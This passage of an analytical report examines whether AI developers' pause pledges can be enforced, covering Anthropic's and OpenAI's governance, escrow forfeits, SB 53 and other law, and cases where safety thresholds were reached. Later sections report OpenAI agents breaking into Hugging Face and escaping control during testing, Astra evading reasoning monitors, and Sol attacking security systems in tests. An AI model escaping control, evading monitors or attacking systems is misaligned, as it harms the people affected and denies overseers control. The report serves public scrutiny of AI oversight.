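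The trust has no direct power to order a pause or dismiss the chief executive. It would have to find out about the danger, replace directors who refused to act, and rely on the new board to instruct or dismiss him. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the company went public required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. That gave the trust time to object to a transfer, but a company can train a dangerous model, or use one internally, without transferring it to anyone.

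Vacancies can weaken the trust further. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. If the trust's remaining three directors had wanted a pause and the other three had opposed it, Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the tie-breaking vote.

Anthropic's founders gained a separate source of power when the company went public in November. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The share's weight adjusts as Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders can't lose control through dilution. Any four of the seven founders can direct the vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews'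 *Anthropic*.

Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after its flotation, can't vote their shares on general matters. Anthropic's leaders are therefore well protected from investors who would dislike a pause, but if a promise depends on the founders' support, nothing stops the founders from dropping it.

A determined majority could also override the trust. According to ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Anthropic used to describe "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. After reading the October filing, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. These employees may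 care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do, but many also hold shares that would lose value in a long pause.

| Who | Power over a pause | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can order a pause or end one | The board can overrule or dismiss him |
| Board majority | Can order a pause, end one or rewrite the safety policy | The trust and the founders choose its members |
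| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace directors who refuse to pause | It can't give orders, and founders and employees can overrule it |
| Any four founders | Can elect three directors and decide ordinary shareholder votes | They don't elect the trust's directors |
| Employees | Can help the founders overrule the trust | They vote only on limited matters |
| Public shareholders | Can sue if they own enough shares | United founders can outvote them |

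The founders' power will eventually end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to replace it. Anyone relying on the founders' goodwill to uphold a pledge would have at least 540 days' warning before the founders lost control, but would have no warning if four of them changed their minds.

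### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the corporation's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

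On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, because the committee can act without first replacing anyone. But its independence is limited. When the new structure began, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. Most of the people who would have to defend an order to stop would therefore also have to answer for the lost sales.

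OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the conditions. If its structure got in the way of a successful IPO, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI would at least have to persuade public officials, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust without government approval.

A body with the legal power to stop a company may be unable to use that power. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A trust or committee that ordered a pause against the wishes of most staff could face the same threat, and if the researchers left, it would have little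 left to control.

### Hostages and bonds

Companies can also back a promise with a hostage, which is something valuable they lose if they break the promise. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied suppliers who must build specialised equipment for one customer. The equipment loses most of its value if the customer cancels, so the supplier hesitates to build it. The customer can reassure the supplier with a deposit that it forfeits if it cancels. The deposit gives the customer a reason not to cancel, and customers who expect to cancel won't want to offer one.

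Williamson also saw that a hostage can tempt whoever receives it to invent an excuse to keep it. He imagined a king who loves his two daughters equally and must hand one over as security. The king should offer the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the company that offers it and little to anyone who helps decide whether the company has broken its promise.

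In September 2019, the Italian energy company Enel issued bonds that carried a small penalty for missing a renewable energy target. It borrowed $1.5 billion at 2.65% interest and agreed to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points if renewable sources made up less than 55% of its generating capacity at the end of 2021. Missing the target would have added $3.75 million a year in interest, but Enel met it.

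Enel did miss a later target. Investors in some of its newer bonds were due extra interest if its power stations emitted more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023, and they emitted about 160. Enel blamed the Italian government's order to burn more coal during the gas crisis, but the interest rate rose automatically anyway. The penalty was small, though. On €10 billion of such bonds, the extra 25 basis points come to €25 million a year, about 0.4% of Enel's ordinary profit of €6.5 billion in 2023.

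AI developers already sign precise conditional contracts when money is at stake. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached specified delivery and deployment milestones. Both sides can check whether a chip has arrived, and each has lawyers and a reason to enforce the terms. A developer could give a safety pledge a similar counterparty by naming a nonprofit in a contract and granting it an express right to sue.

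A team led by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a contract of this kind in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. In an invented example, the company owes 1% of any profit above 0.1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $120 billion, so a company that makes $600 billion owes 1% of the remaining $480 billion, or $4.8 billion. The team argued that directors could lawfully sign because courts give companies wide latitude over charitable giving and because the promise could earn goodwill.

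Like a pause pledge, the windfall clause is easiest to sign when the trigger seems unlikely. By the time the payment fell due, the company would be rich enough to fight it in court for years or to move its profits into another business. Taking back money that a third party already holds is harder than breaking a promise to pay later.

### A forfeit for releasing a model too soon

An AI developer could combine these ideas by placing money in escrow with an independent agent and forfeiting it if the developer released a model past a capability threshold without certified safeguards. This forfeit is B in the follow-through inequality. For the forfeit alone to deter a breach, it must be at least G/q, where G is what the developer gains by not waiting and q is the chance that it has to pay.

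The earlier estimates of Anthropic's lost sales in a delay give a rough idea of G, though they overstate the lost profit.

| Delay that the company avoids | Gain from early release | Forfeit needed if q is 80% | Forfeit needed if q is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Three months | $4.8 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Six months | $19.4 billion | $24.3 billion | $48.5 billion |

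A fixed forfeit would suit only one length of delay, so the amount should grow the longer the uncertified model stays on sale. With q at 80%, Anthropic might deposit $25 billion and lose $1 billion for a breach of up to a month, $6 billion for up to three months and the full $25 billion for up to six. The deposit would be about a fifth of the roughly $117 billion that Zinner reports Anthropic expected to keep from its flotation and the accompanying private share sale.

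The company would still own the money and earn interest on it. If safe government debt paid 4% and Anthropic had to borrow at about 8.5%, the rate at which thezvi saw its junior debt trading, the deposit would cost it about $1.1 billion a year. That is a lot to pay for a promise it might never need to keep, but a company that expected to break the promise would also stand to lose the $25 billion.

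The company should have to obtain a certificate before releasing any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power, so that the judge does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The certificate would state that the model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were adequate. If the company released the model without one, it would lose the money it had put in escrow. A release is public, so the escrow agent would only need to check whether a certificate existed. Three assessors could issue certificates by majority vote. The company would choose one, a nonprofit with an enforceable right under the contract would choose another, and those two would choose the chair. The assessors would receive the same fee whatever they decided, and neither they nor the nonprofit would receive any of the forfeited money.

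A rival would be a poor beneficiary because it would then have a reason to lobby for a refusal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so paying a charity close to the company would soften the loss. A government fund for responding to biological and cyber attacks would be better, provided its managers had no influence over the assessors. The contract should also require the nonprofit's consent to any amendment. Otherwise, the company and the escrow agent could cancel the contract when a release looked profitable.

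American courts might not enforce the forfeit in such a contract, because they generally reject terms that set a punishment for breach rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. They might allow a large figure because the harm from a dangerous model is so hard to estimate, but $25 billion would certainly be open to challenge. A later board could also cite *Omnicare* and argue that the forfeit left it no real choice. Authority in the charter and a contract under the 2024 amendment would help answer that argument, though no court has ruled on anything like this.

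Developers could also game the terms. A company might offer a model to paying customers and call them "selected testers", license it to a related business, or choose assessors who hoped for more work from it. The contract could count any outside access except approved testing as a release, and bar assessors from other paid work for the company. The contract would still miss a dangerous model used only by the company's own staff, unless evaluators inside the company could report it.

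Even a $25 billion forfeit may be too small, since it is less than 2% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic. If investors thought that an early release would secure a lasting lead and valued the company 3% higher, they would gain $45 billion, more than enough to cover the forfeit. The founders could put their own shares at risk instead. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings totaling about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price. But the founders had already promised 80% of their shares to charity, so losing those would not hurt them much. The remaining 20% is worth about $28 billion.

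A forfeit might even make a breach seem more acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Many more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for a service. A developer that paid $6 billion might likewise tell its customers that it had settled the matter. If paying reduced the developer's reputational loss by more than the amount of the forfeit, the promise would become less credible. A forfeit larger than any plausible gain from the breach would avoid this problem, but one the size of Enel's could weaken the promise.

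Some investors would also profit from a breach. Enel's bondholders received more interest because the company missed its target, so they had no financial reason to press it to meet the target. If an AI developer paid its forfeit to an unconnected fund, it would avoid that conflict, but its suppliers would still gain from a release. Google, AMD, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft all own Anthropic stock and sell the company chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

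Google's contracts gave it further leverage over Anthropic. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google could tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic might lose some of that money if a pause caused it to miss those targets, so a forfeit for releasing too soon would have to exceed the funding lost by waiting. Google later provided $10 billion of its promised financing by buying shares at the flotation, and Anthropic keeps that money whether or not it pauses.

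## When can the law enforce a published safety commitment?

A published pledge to pause is not normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in exchange for it. Breaking it can still lead to a legal penalty (L in the inequality C ≤ d(R + L + B) + V) in four main ways.

| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | What the company risks | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
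| A statute that makes developers follow their own frameworks | In California, only the attorney general | The company did not do what it wrote | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Rewrite the framework first, or dispute its meaning |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | The company's statements were likely to mislead the public | Court orders, repayment of profits and, under some laws, fines | Avoid specific claims, or announce a retreat openly |
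| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | An important statement was false or misleading, and often that the company knew it | Damages for investors' losses | Stay vague, give warnings, or show that investors lost nothing |
| Contract or charity law | The parties to a contract; for a charity, mainly attorneys general | A binding promise or charitable duty existed, and the company broke it | Damages, or an order to perform | Show that the promise bound nobody, or that the claim came too late |

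Consumer and securities law mostly punish a company for misleading people about a pledge, not for breaking it. An honest announcement that the pledge is over will usually protect the company from then on.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

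The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company chooses its own thresholds and responses, and it may change them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a weaker commitment may take effect before the public learns of it.

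To enforce a pledge to pause, the attorney general would have to show that the pledge was in the framework at the time, that the trigger, as the company defined it, had occurred, and that the company did not pause. Members of the public can't sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

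The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a large developer. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A court would have to count 4,800 violations for the fines to match the $4.8 billion in sales that a three-month delay might lose, and no court has yet decided how to count violations. The law probably has more effect through d and R, because it forces companies to put their promises in writing and lets a public official accuse them of breaking one.

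SB 53 also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law's definition of these incidents focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed earlier state legislation, asked California to require developers to monitor models for such attacks during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

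New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which could matter more than a larger fine because, without an auditor, an attorney general may never learn that a company ignored its own test results.

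### The European Union's AI Act

A company can't escape its basic duties under the European Union's AI Act by rewriting its own policy. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

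For a company with annual sales of $67 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, the maximum fine is about $2 billion. That is more than the $0.7 billion in sales that a one-month delay might cost, but much less than what a three-month delay might cost.

Most leading developers follow the EU AI Act through a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, define in advance which risks they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

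Signatories still propose their own standard of acceptable risk, so the Code doesn't solve the problem of companies judging themselves. But the European Commission can reject a weakened framework as inadequate, whereas a California prosecutor has to take the framework largely as the company wrote it. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too early to say how willing it is to reject weakened frameworks.

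### The first complaints under SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have installed them.

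OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

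OpenAI's defence is awkward, since it wrote the text and could have clarified it before release, but it might still work in court. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are reluctant to penalise someone who followed a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. If California's courts treated SB 53 as a penalty law, a developer could benefit from its own vague drafting.

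The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. In a separate framework published in May, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. This complaint depends less on judgement than the first, because anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the reports. But OpenAI could have assigned them internally, so an investigator would have to ask for its records.

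### Does a duty to comply lead companies to promise less?

If a company can be fined only for breaking the promises in its legally required framework, it has a reason to make that framework narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal frameworks from their older voluntary policies. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will use other documents where regulatory duties exceed or differ from the policy. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53.

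OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address legal requirements in both California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists several promises in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI left out of the new framework. The most important is the promise to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold. The new framework mostly covers models released to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company. Outside experts also have a smaller role in the new framework, since OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input.

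If the new document is the only one that SB 53 makes binding, OpenAI could break its promise to halt without risking a fine under that law. A prosecutor might argue that a company can't choose which of its published safety frameworks counts, but no court has settled the question.

The law also led OpenAI to promise more in some areas. The new framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control. The European Code specifically requires signatories to assess both risks. This suggests that companies add promises where a law sets minimum contents and leave out burdensome ones elsewhere. OpenAI published the new framework three months after the Codex complaint, but the timing doesn't show that it was trying to escape the complaint, because it also needed a framework for Europe.

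The fine alone can hardly explain such caution. If a company thought it had a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and was sure to be fined $1 million if it did, the expected cost would be only $200,000. Lawyers' fees, an intrusive investigation and the embarrassment of losing in court would matter more. But if a legislature raised the fine to billions of dollars without specifying what frameworks must contain, companies would have a much stronger reason to delete any promise to pause.

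### When a broken promise becomes deception

The FTC can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For a first offence, it usually obtains an order to stop, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 it has had much less power to recover money. Breaking an order can lead to a large penalty. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

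An FTC official confirmed in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. If the inquiry ended in an order that included a company's safety promises, the company could no longer drop them by publishing a new policy. So far the agency has not confirmed any finding that anybody broke the law.

State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from users, according to the Florida Attorney General. In August, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records on the Hugging Face attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports.

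California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

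The complaint's cover cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show that the assurances were likely to deceive the public, but not that a particular customer relied on them. The state is asking for court orders, the profits from any misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

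That figure looks even smaller than the fine in SB 53, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting a huge number of individual communications as separate violations. If a court counted a million violations by OpenAI (a hypothetical number), the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

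OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major developer had identified. That is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its own controls inaccurately. The company may have a stronger defense in arguing that its general assurances about security did not rule out failures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

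The case also shows that a breach is hard to detect, even with a subpoena. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office says the full scale of the problem is still unknown.

Consumer law would be much less useful against Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, because the company announced it openly. A prosecutor would have to show that the old promise was insincere when Anthropic made it, or that the company kept advertising it after deciding to drop it.

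### Puffery and the stock market

Courts dismiss some claims by investors because the company's statement was puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery, but "We have tested every model we sell for its ability to help make biological weapons" is not, because it is a factual claim that investors could prove false.

A company's published principles are often vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court covering California rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived investors by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive then violated. The court regarded the code as a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone would follow it. AI developers could make the same argument about the goals in their safety frameworks, although a precise trigger and response are harder to describe as aspirations.

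Investors can sometimes sue over a company's published safety claims, as a case about coal mining shows. In 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had assured investors that safety was its first priority and had published injury rates to support the claim. Investors alleged that the rates were false and that the company was concealing serious safety violations. In 2012, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on the ground that Massey's statements were puffery, meaning promotional talk too vague for investors to rely on, because Massey had used them to reassure the market about its safety record. The ruling didn't decide whether Massey had lied, and the case later settled for $265 million.

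Breaking a pledge to pause doesn't make the pledge fraudulent if the company meant it at the time. To prove fraud, investors would need evidence that executives never intended to pause, or that they had secretly decided not to while still telling the market that they would.

Anthropic faced stronger rules once it listed its shares in November 2026. Anyone who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over an important false statement in its registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive. Federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. The promises in Anthropic's prospectus therefore have less protection than similar promises in its later reports.

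For those later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But they can now bring a class action more easily, because courts may presume that people who bought at the market price relied on what the company had told the market. Suppose news of a concealed breach cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 2%, and investors had bought a fifth of the shares at the inflated price. Their claimed losses would be $6 billion, far more than any likely fine under SB 53.

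A stock market listing may also make a company more willing to declare that a commitment's trigger has been met, because shareholders could sue if it kept quiet about such a finding. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that its threshold for automated research had been met, though it is unclear whether lawyers prompted the disclosure.

However, securities law protects investors, not the people a dangerous model might harm. If a company broke its pledge by releasing a model early and the release made its shares rise, investors would have no loss to recover. A company can also warn in general terms that it may change its safety policies, as long as it doesn't present a change it has already made as only a possibility.

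### Contracts, charities and founding promises

People who rely on a published policy can rarely enforce it as a contract. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota rejected such a claim by passengers of Northwest Airlines, which had given their data to NASA despite a privacy policy on its website. The court considered the policy too general to be a contract, and the passengers hadn't claimed to have read it.

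A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of a company's pause pledge might have a stronger case. American courts sometimes compensate people who reasonably relied on a clear promise, even without a contract. The company would reply that relying on the policy was unreasonable because the policy said it could change. A signed agreement with a named nonprofit would avoid most of these problems.

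Charity law covers promises that donors and the public could not otherwise enforce. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued its leaders for abandoning the charitable purpose he said he had funded. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding. It does show that when a company abandons a promise gradually, a claimant who waits for an unmistakable breach may miss the deadline to sue.

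The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed than a donor to hold a developer to its commitment, because they can enforce a charity's duties on behalf of the public. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI made 20 concessions to them in return for permission to restructure. OpenAI's corporation must adopt the 2018 charter, including the promise to stop and assist, and must report each year on its progress towards its mission.

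Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, testified in Musk's case that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no pushback. This is the best evidence so far that a power that charity regulators protected has slowed a release, though Kolter did not say when or why the committee made the requests. The committee existed before the agreements took effect, so it may have made them before then.

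Attorneys general may still decide not to use their powers. OpenAI had a year from October 2025 to name a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, and had not done so after ten months. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California in May 2026 to revisit the whole agreement. The coalition had to ask the state because members of the public generally have no right to enforce a charity's duties themselves.

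### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that does not by itself open any of these legal routes. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company just for failing to appoint the auditor. A company that falsely told customers or investors that it had appointed one could still face a claim for deception.

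## What have AI developers done when their triggers were reached?

By December 2026 no court had made an AI developer carry out a promised pause, so the evidence about whether developers keep their commitments comes from what they did without a court order. In four main cases, Anthropic or OpenAI reported that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold that called for stronger safeguards.

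| Case | Promise at the time | What the company found | Who judged the response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections unless tests show the model is clearly below the threshold | It could not rule the threshold out | Anthropic | Kept after rewording |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Safeguards before release if a model is High in biology | It treated the product as High, as a precaution | OpenAI, after outside tests | Kept |
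| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | It treated the model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | OpenAI | Kept on misuse, unclear on misalignment |
| OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026 | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified them | It could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | OpenAI | Kept on safeguards, unclear on the halt |

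The verdicts cover only whether the company did what it had written, and they rest mostly on the company's own reports.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough to trigger the commitment under its policy.

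Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 protections in place. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened questions and answers and blocked help with weapons. It also reported more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. This limit gives staff time to notice a theft.

The response seems to have been manageable for Anthropic. The company did not report delaying the release, and the classifiers covered a narrow subject that few customers ask about. In early 2025, its researchers had estimated that a version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

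Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days earlier, so the verdict is "kept after rewording". Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have met the older standard. The amendment didn't change the safeguards against misuse, so Anthropic clearly kept that half of the promise.

### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI had a similar threshold in biology, called High, for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In June 2025 the company described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached that level. In July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which was the first product it treated as High, and it did so without definitive proof that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

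OpenAI added monitors that watched for dangerous biological requests. Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. This is better outside evidence than there is in the other three cases, although OpenAI still decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Its framework also required High security for the model's weights, but outsiders have little evidence that OpenAI met this requirement beyond the company's own statements.

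GPT-5.3-Codex received the cybersecurity rating in February 2026. The Midas Project's complaint and OpenAI's defence both depend on whether the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues something its developer did not intend) even if the model could not work alone for long periods.

The text gives some support to both OpenAI and its critics. OpenAI's table lists risks and required safeguards in neighbouring columns. The risk column describes a model that could get round sandboxes and monitors "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI reads the table as requiring the safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which its critics dispute. A reader could not have told in advance what the company would do, so "unclear" seems the fair verdict.

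Later events made the gap look more serious. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was not monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026). The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The framework lists monitoring only as one possible safeguard, so its absence doesn't prove that OpenAI violated the framework. But OpenAI had warned in the same table that such a model "could compromise OpenAI’s ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

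### Astra and the instruction to halt

Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI had promised to act during development, before it had a product to sell, and to halt work until it had specified adequate safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
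| 18 August | Was running some Astra training, with many other workloads still paused and its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to selected testers |

The trigger almost certainly occurred. OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. In another test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws that nobody had asked it to find.

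OpenAI also did much of what it had promised on safeguards. It isolated Astra's training from the internet more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all the model's tool use. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to defeat its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built other tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

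However, OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day it released Astra, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. Because this weakened one of the protections against bad behaviour, OpenAI's case for release depended heavily on Astra being better behaved.

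It is harder to decide whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It never announced a halt to all work on Astra, and some training was running on 18 August. The company could argue that the duty to halt had not begun, because until September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported at the time that the August finding was preliminary and not a classification. The framework also required extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it put the instruction to halt beside the threshold itself.

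OpenAI could also argue that its stricter controls were the missing standard, so it no longer had a reason to halt. Outsiders can't check this, because the company described the controls only in general terms and said in mid-August that it had started to put them in place. It was also still rewriting the framework at the time.

OpenAI announced in one statement that the trigger had been reached and that it had complied, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. If a company always announces the two together, outsiders can never catch it breaking its commitment. Anthropic's 2025 wording made this harder because it applied as soon as the company was unsure whether the trigger had been reached.

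The response took engineering work and computing power, and it delayed research, but OpenAI still put Astra on sale 27 days after the first warning. The company had signalled early that it would. Two days after the warning, Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quoted Sam Altman rejecting a strategy of keeping "powerful models to a chosen few". OpenAI's main lasting concession is its restriction of some features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that this also blocks some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

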